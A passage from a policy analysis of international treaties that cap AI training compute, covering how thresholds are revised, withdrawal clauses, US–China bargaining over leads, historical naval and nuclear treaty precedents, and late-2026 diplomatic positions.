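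The voting rules also make it easier to raise the threshold for everyone than to exempt a single medical model. Under the book site's *Article IV*, an exception needs ten of 15 votes. Eight governments that failed to get an exception could pass a general increase instead, as long as the director-general proposed it. The two-thirds rule makes sense as a barrier to favours for particular projects, but a general increase should be at least as hard to pass.

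*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggests that a real treaty would probably leave numbers such as the FLOP thresholds out of its main text. They could go in an annex, but under the draft, annexes are revised by a conference of all members that is required to meet only once a year. Without a special rule, moving the thresholds there could make them slower to change. The annotations also suggest separate procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each one matters and how quickly technology could overtake it. Members could then keep a fast procedure for the FLOP thresholds and a slower one for, say, the definition of an AI chip.

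*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, establishes a "Moratorium Threshold" among the treaty's general obligations. Unless the threshold has its own revision procedure, every change to it will require a full amendment. The conditional treaty by Scholefield and colleagues instead leaves the number to national AI safety institutes. If one institute wants 10^25 FLOP and another wants 10^26, the members still need to know which number applies in the meantime.

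### When nobody agrees

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a proposed change fails without consensus, so the existing threshold stays in place and allows more capable models each year. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run just under 10^22 FLOP could match a run of 10^24 FLOP at signature after about four years and two months. Developers could then reach, without approval, the capability the treaty was meant to ban. The draft's restrictions on AI research are meant to prevent this, and the treaty would depend heavily on them if the council were deadlocked.

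A treaty could have a different default. The table assumes a licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP, threefold progress a year, and three years without agreement. The third column gives the compute that the largest run allowed without a licence would have needed with the methods available at signature.

| Default | Threshold after three years | Equivalent at signature | Who gains from refusing to agree |
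|---|---|---|---|
| The old number stays | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | Governments that want looser rules |
| The number falls threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 | Governments that want stricter rules |
| The treaty expires | None | No limit | Governments that expect to win a race |
| A temporary cut to 3 × 10^24 ends | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | Governments that opposed the cut |
| A temporary rise to 3 × 10^25 ends | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | Governments that opposed the rise |

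A fixed compute threshold most helps developers with the best methods, because they can do more with the same compute. It also helps developers trying to catch up, who can eventually build a model as capable as earlier frontier models without a licence.

Automatic tightening puts the burden on those who want to keep the threshold where it is. A cautious government no longer has to win a vote every year to lower the threshold, but it could also block every correction and let it fall far below what the danger justifies. This would hurt countries whose companies already have strong models less than countries whose companies still have to train them.

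If a treaty expires unless it is renewed, a government that would be content without one is in the strongest position, since it only has to refuse to renew. Finke adds that developers who expect the treaty to lapse would spend its last months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists could organise their campaigns around the expiry date.

The thirty-day rule in both drafts can return the threshold to its earlier value, which favours whoever opposed the last change. A government that dislikes an urgent cut can let it expire, though on the council in the book site's draft it would need enough allies to prevent a majority.

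Treaty members could instead treat cuts and increases differently, because a developer can carry out a delayed training run later, but a model trained during a trial increase still exists after the threshold goes back down. An urgent cut would stay until the council agreed to lift it, while a trial increase would end unless the council agreed to keep it. Governments would want protection against an overcautious director-general, perhaps a maximum size for each cut and a limit of six months instead of thirty days.

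### Conditions for raising the limit

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until advanced AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. As possible evidence of this, they suggest a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend), expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project. These conditions appear in their discussion of the treaty, but not in its revision or duration clauses. Legally, the council could therefore raise the threshold even if none of them had been met, or refuse to raise it even if all of them had.

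Finke studies how such conditions could become part of a treaty. He imagines that NATO members and China have signed a treaty capping training compute, while some other countries retain a smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI. He considers both relaxation conditions, which raise the cap, and termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently.

Older treaties offer little precedent. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none states criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Several have rules about duration instead. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years and allowed five-year extensions. Most of the rules concern countries that want to withdraw before the goal is reached.

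He proposes four qualities to look for in a condition:

- Accuracy. The condition should track the real risk, even when companies work to satisfy it on paper or someone tries to keep the restrictions in place after they have stopped being useful.
- Verifiability. Governments should be able to tell whether someone has met it, using evidence they all trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty. A government whose view of AI changes should have a plausible way out, or it may break the agreement instead.
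- Precedent. Governments have more confidence in arrangements that have worked before.

Finke ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He grades seven options:

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
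| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable but acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether the AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, so the condition would also need a minimum severity, or nobody would meet it. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident deliberately. Even a year without incidents would be little evidence that larger models, which the treaty had kept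 developers from training, are safe.

A global project could let its members spend more on safety without fear of being overtaken. But if lifting the cap required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

Preparedness is the only option with a high grade for accuracy. It covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with more powerful AI. Finke gives examples of what a condition might require: mathematical proof that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs, a full explanation of a model's outputs using concepts people can understand, or a report from each government on how it would handle mass unemployment. He doesn't recommend any of these yet, and he thinks none would be enough alone.

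He therefore recommends setting the conditions for raising the cap at a later date. The cap would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

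This is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments mainly to research and led to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke puts the restrictions first, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. Members would also learn how the cap affects safety research before deciding what to require of it.

The weak point is that the cap ends unless members agree otherwise. A government that wanted it to end could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. Finke requires members to agree on the conditions so that they are neither too lax nor too strict, and suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide if unanimity seems unlikely. Using a subset would make obstruction harder, but the treaty would still end if the subset disagreed. Keeping the cap until members accepted some conditions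 would be safer, though governments that worry about being bound forever would be less willing to sign.

Five years is also a long time to keep a cap fixed. If training efficiency triples each year, a training run at the cap would by then be equivalent to a run 243 times as large when the treaty was signed.

### How much notice to leave

Finke would let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The emergency he has in mind is that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the cap before that country could overtake them. He chose four months because that is the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built, although the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale should take 12 months. Roughly 70% of the 86 international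 agreements in a study he cites require longer notice.

This reasoning works only if the cap is high enough that a run at the cap needs a large new data centre. At 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could use an existing site with 10,000 H100s and finish in little more than two days, so four months would be far too long. Finke recognises that smaller facilities could shorten the time. He also says he would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

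A treaty without an exit clause would be hard to leave legally. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it could end with the consent of every member, but one country could withdraw only if the members had meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to it. A country might also cite a fundamental change that nobody had foreseen as grounds for leaving. Finke thinks an outsider close to overtaking the members might count as such a change.

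Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, as does Article XV of the book-site draft. The notice period is meant to disarm the departing country, which must hand over or disable every group of chips above the 16-chip limit, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other members may still use force if it later tries to build superintelligence. A government that left because an outsider was catching up would have to give up the hardware it wanted to compete with, so it would have good reason to ignore the procedure. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal can fail, and mention that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the non-proliferation treaty.

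### A sudden improvement in methods

A treaty that automatically cuts its threshold to a third each year would still need an emergency power to respond to sudden advances in training methods. If a laboratory discovered a method that cut the compute needed for any capability by a factor of 7.2, the gain Scher and colleagues cite for the transformer, it would achieve nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. The automatic rule would lower the threshold by only about 9% in the first month.

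Under their draft, the director-general could restore the original margins the same day. The ban threshold would fall from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the approval threshold from 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^21, and the chip limit from 16 to 2. If either government then refused to confirm the cuts, all three numbers would go back up after thirty days.

Even so, developers couldn't use the new method in runs above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body added it to the list of approved techniques. Below that level, the largest run would be equivalent to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP with the old methods, still far under the original ban. If progress then continued at threefold a year, the two governments would have about two years and five months to resolve their dispute before unmonitored runs reached the level of the original ban. They would have less time if the discovery were larger, and none if it were hundredfold.

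A licensing treaty without a list of approved methods would have much less protection. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a developer with 10,000 H100s who expected a veto could wait out the thirty days and then complete an unlicensed run just below the old threshold in another 23 days.

The council proposed on the book site could confirm the cut by majority vote within a day or two. Its success would then depend on the outvoted governments enforcing it on their own companies. Finke's plan deals only with raising the cap, so it would have to borrow an emergency rule to lower it.

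### Credible progress in safety

Suppose that researchers report several years of success in making AI systems safe, and the technical body wants to raise the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. The emergency power would normally not apply, because waiting poses no security risk. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either government could veto the increase without saying what further evidence it wanted. On the book site's council, six votes could pass it even if both governments objected.

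Both drafts let the technical body test models from declared training runs to see whether the thresholds need revising, as the book site's *Article XIII* sets out. But those models are normally below the ban threshold, and members would want to know about models above it. Before proposing a general increase, the technical body could use its power to make exceptions to allow a few larger runs under close supervision, then test the resulting models.

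Passing a test once may not be enough to justify raising the threshold. Finke describes a system designed to refuse harmful requests, which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to break. None of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A relaxation condition based on the original test would have let the threshold rise too soon. If governments agreed on the conditions in advance, as Finke proposes, they would at least have to argue about the quality of the test before anyone had a result to defend.

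A veto would also achieve less than it seems to, because even if the ban stayed at 10^24 FLOP, better methods would give developers the capability of today's 10^25 FLOP runs in about two years. To prevent this, a government would have to get the other government's consent to lower the limit or tell its own inspectors to start refusing runs.

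## Bargaining between leading and lagging AI states

Before using or giving up a veto, a government will work out how the proposed threshold would affect its own developers and its rivals'. The same threshold could stop one country's largest projects and leave another's untouched, depending on how far each country has progressed and whether the treaty requires licenses for training runs above it or bans them.

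### What each government wants from the number

A leading country could want a threshold above the models its own companies plan to train, so that they don't have to apply for licenses. It could instead want one just above its rival's largest model, which would stop the rival from training a bigger one, provided the treaty bans runs above the threshold and lets everyone keep the models they already have.

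The lagging state mainly fears that a ban on models above a set threshold would keep it in second place. A high threshold would worry it less, because its developers could keep scaling up their models after the leading state's developers had to stop.

The United States leads, with China second. Finke cites an estimate by Emberson that American models are around seven months ahead. The gap in computing power is probably wider. Epoch AI's researchers counted large AI clusters in early 2025 and found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. But they thought their list covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, and the figures are now well over a year old. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was defending American export controls, as saying that China's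 own chip industry is "probably many years behind".

A country with few chips but good methods might welcome a compute threshold, which favours efficient developers. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold. In seven months, effective compute would grow about fivefold. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute that was only seven months behind would therefore need methods about twice as efficient as the leader's. Under an equal cap on compute, it would train the better model. This doesn't show that Chinese methods are better, since the tenfold gap is an assumption and followers can also learn from the leader's published work or distil its models.

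Countries without frontier developers have less at stake in the initial threshold. They care more about whether they can get chips and models, and whether they will have a vote if the threshold later falls far enough to cover their universities.

### How long the follower needs to catch up

Suppose the leader's largest training run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the follower's took a tenth of that, and both increase their largest run fivefold a year. The follower then reaches any threshold above the leader's current level this long after the leader:

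lag in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth) = log(10) ÷ log(5) ≈ 1.4

The interval between the two countries is about 17 months. The threshold does not appear in the formula, so raising it postpones the date for both countries by the same amount.

The leader reaches a threshold of 10^27 FLOP after 5 months and the follower after 22. If the treaty bans larger runs, the leader's runs stop growing in month 5, and the follower's runs match them in size 17 months later.

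If the treaty requires a licence instead, the leader can keep increasing the size of its training runs but must apply for each one above 10^27 FLOP, while the follower needs no licence until month 22. If officials approved every application immediately, the leader's largest run would have reached 10^28 FLOP by then, still ten times the follower's.

Approval will take time, though. If each application takes three months and developers prepare their next run while they wait, each of the leader's runs starts three months later than it otherwise would. The follower's lag shrinks from 17 months to 14, and the gap in compute from tenfold to less than sevenfold. A six-month wait would cut the gap to about 4.5-fold. The original gap returns once the follower's runs also need approval. A leader could therefore reasonably care more about how fast the licensing body works than about the exact threshold.

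Lower thresholds have different effects, because one or both countries have already passed them:

| Threshold | As a ban, if everyone keeps existing models | As a licensing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Neither can train a model as large as its existing ones, and the leader's is ten times the size of the follower's | Both must apply from the first day |
| 10^26 FLOP | The leader must train smaller models than before, while the follower can still double its largest run | The leader must apply from the first day, the follower after 5 months |
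| 10^27 FLOP | The leader stops growing after 5 months, and the follower draws level after 22 | The leader must apply after 5 months, the follower after 22 |

A ban on training above a low compute threshold would preserve the leader's head start only temporarily. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would match the leader's existing model after about 18 months, and one trained with 10^25 FLOP after about three and a half years. The leader could extend its lead by improving its existing model with post-training, unless the treaty also limited post-training.

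The lag depends heavily on the gap and on the growth rate:

| Follower's largest run | Both grow twofold a year | Both grow fivefold a year | Both grow tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 19 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| A tenth | 40 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| A hundredth | 80 months | 34 months | 24 months |

If the countries grow at different rates, the level of the threshold matters. Suppose export controls hold the follower to threefold growth a year while the leader continues at fivefold. The follower then reaches 10^27 FLOP about 28 months after the leader, and 10^28 about 36 months after. If the rates are reversed, the lags are 15 and 7 months. So a ban with a high threshold suits whichever country expects to grow faster, and two governments that were both confident of winning might both ask for one.

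### Battleships and cruisers

Unequal rivals have agreed on numerical arms limits before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, five countries limited their fleets of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the strongest weapons at sea. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3.

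Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, based the ratio on the fleets as they stood in 1921. He counted unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were, which suited the United States because it had so many under construction. The Japanese delegates asked for 70% of the American total and got 60%. American codebreakers were reading their telegrams, so Hughes knew Japan would accept 60%. Negotiators who based compute limits on existing capacity would have a similar argument over data centres still being built.

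In return, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which would make it harder for either to fight a war near Japan. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. To balance it, the United States completed two more battleships with guns of the same size, and Britain got permission to build two new ones. Britain also kept the *Hood*, which displaced more than 40,000 tons, although the treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000. If a compute treaty let one country keep a model far above the ban's threshold, its rivals might ask to train one to match.

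The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many each navy could build. Britain already had cruisers of nearly that size and wanted to keep them, and American planners wanted big cruisers for the Pacific. Most cruisers of the time were much smaller, but after 1922 all five navies built up to the limit because nobody wanted to send a smaller ship against a 10,000-ton one. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser totals in 1927, and the United States, Britain and Japan settled on them only in 1930. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded 10,000 tons, and the treaty provided no inspectors to check.

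A compute threshold resembles the cruiser limit because it caps the size of each training run but not the number of runs. If runs above 10^26 FLOP were banned, developers would have good reason to train many models just below that limit, including some they would otherwise have made smaller. Governments that wanted to prevent this would need a second limit, on each country's total training compute, which would revive the argument over ratios.

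Ratios could also apply to the size of a training run. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a country restricted to 60% of another's compute would reach the same capability about six months later. That is close to the present gap between American and Chinese models, so a ratio of 5:3 would roughly preserve it. But many Japanese naval officers resented their ratio as a mark of inferiority, and in December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice needed to end the Washington Naval Treaty. A Chinese government would probably object to a ratio for the same reason. A single limit for both countries would at least treat them as equals, even if the leader would give up more.

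### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, while every other member gave up the right to acquire any. In exchange, the other members received promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament, but India never joined the treaty.

Non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that its five nuclear-armed members have not done enough to disarm. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without consensus on a final document, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

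A ban with a low threshold that let everyone keep existing models would create a similar division between countries that had trained a frontier model by the signing date and countries that had not. The leading countries could keep a promise of access more easily than the nuclear powers can, because they could serve foreign users from data centres they controlled. But those users would depend on a service that the leading countries could withdraw.

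### What the two sides could trade

Letting countries keep models whose parameters are already public concedes little, because those parameters can't be recalled. Letting them keep models that companies run privately is a real concession to the leader, and a follower could reasonably ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to those models on fixed terms. The leader would worry that the follower might use this access to distil the models, training its own on their outputs.

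Exemptions for medicine or weather forecasting would be easier to trade, even though they require inspections, because neither country gains much from blocking the other's.

Staged thresholds could settle a dispute over how soon the follower catches up. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the follower in the earlier example catches up after 22 months. If the leader finds this too soon, the treaty could limit the follower to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the first two years and 5 × 10^26 for the third, then apply the same 10^27 limit to both. The leader would keep its advantage for another 14 months, and the follower would get a guaranteed date for equal treatment, which Japan never had. The Montreal Protocol also staged its limits, but in favor of developing countries, which got more time to comply.

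Chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced Nvidia chip available to Chinese buyers is the H200, which requires a licence and which Bessent called second-tier. In the example, a follower held to threefold growth a year needs 33 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. If access to better chips restored fivefold growth, it would need 22 months. The leader could insist that the chips go only to registered data centres, which would also make verification easier.

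China might not value the offer highly. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States will have less to offer, and more chips will be made outside the supply chain that inspectors can most easily follow.

For countries without frontier models, Scher and colleagues suggest offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions if these incentives fail. But these countries can already get some of these benefits without accepting limits on training. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, which the United States signed in November 2026 with nine partners, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Prokerala's *Trump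 opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, China's president, announced $20 million for cooperation among Pacific economies in areas including digital technology. One 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about seven times that amount at $2 per H100-hour, so a treaty could easily offer more.

States can offer seats on the technical body without giving up chips, and a seat gives a country influence over every later threshold. A lagging state might accept an unfavorable initial threshold in exchange for a strong say in revising it. Countries without frontier developers might settle for seats without a veto, as long as their experts could see the evidence before a vote.

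The size of the gap also affects how patient the leader can be. Finke expects a leader with a larger lead, if mainly worried about risk, to care more about the accuracy of the conditions for relaxation and less about verifiability and precedent. A leader only seven months ahead has little time for slow, careful tests unless its rival has to wait for the same tests.

### Military projects

Armed forces would probably resist a threshold more than anyone else. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, as writing that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists the advantages both countries hope for, from better intelligence analysis to faster target selection. A government that expected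 AI to bring such military gains would not want to tell a rival how large its military models were, or let inspectors near the chips.

Even a small exemption could defeat a ban. If a country had a million H100s and could use 5% of them for secret military work, those 50,000 chips would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in eight months at 50% utilisation, as much as the leader's largest run in the example. Its rival could not be sure that the country had stopped such runs, and would probably demand an exemption of the same size.

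A general-purpose model trained for an army can also write software for a bank, so a company might train a model under a defence contract and then sell it commercially. The 1922 naval treaty addressed the reverse problem, that governments could turn merchant ships into warships. It banned peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, except strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. A compute treaty could similarly require a licence before anyone moved a military model into civilian use.

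That rule would suit a licensing treaty meant mainly to make commercial models safe, but it would not be enough for a government that fears the training itself or the theft of a military model. That government would need the same limit on military runs, with checks that were carried out in a neutral data centre and revealed only the number of operations. Generals would have grounds to refuse, because a determined state might defeat those checks.

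Governments have found it easier to agree on how they use military AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Under an agreement like this, neither country has to reveal anything about its models, and both can still train models of any size.

### Positions in late 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with another exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese account, as Lonergan quotes it, was more cautious, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and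 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

Lonergan points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain AI development in either country. She calls them confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

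On 10 November, Bessent also said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods would make disputes over capability results easier to settle under a future licensing treaty.

Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Renting chips abroad had been one way for Chinese developers to get around the limits on buying them.

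Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. In his speech there, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Prokerala, relying on White House pool reports, quotes him as saying "robust regulation" instead. A binding international threshold would be hard to reconcile with either version. At home, his government has relied on a voluntary accord with AI companies, which places no obligations on other countries.

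Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi, and Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks, according to the Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but the Chinese account doesn't mention such an agreement, so the claim needs better evidence. The two leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

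China has been friendlier to common rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July. One would expect this from the lagging state, since many rules would bind the leader first. China also gives up little by supporting them while the United States refuses. Neither government appears to have proposed a compute threshold to the other, and Bessent still describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That view would make it especially hard to win support in Washington for a ban that let China catch up.

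Some people have also claimed that American and Chinese experts jointly proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but no original document with that number seems to be public. The claim may come from two sets of recommendations described in The Straits Times, one by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and the other by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the same US–China dialogue. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposed a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a military hotline, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the term for different levels of autonomy. These recommendations concern what military AI may do, regardless of its size, and neither government has officially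 endorsed them.
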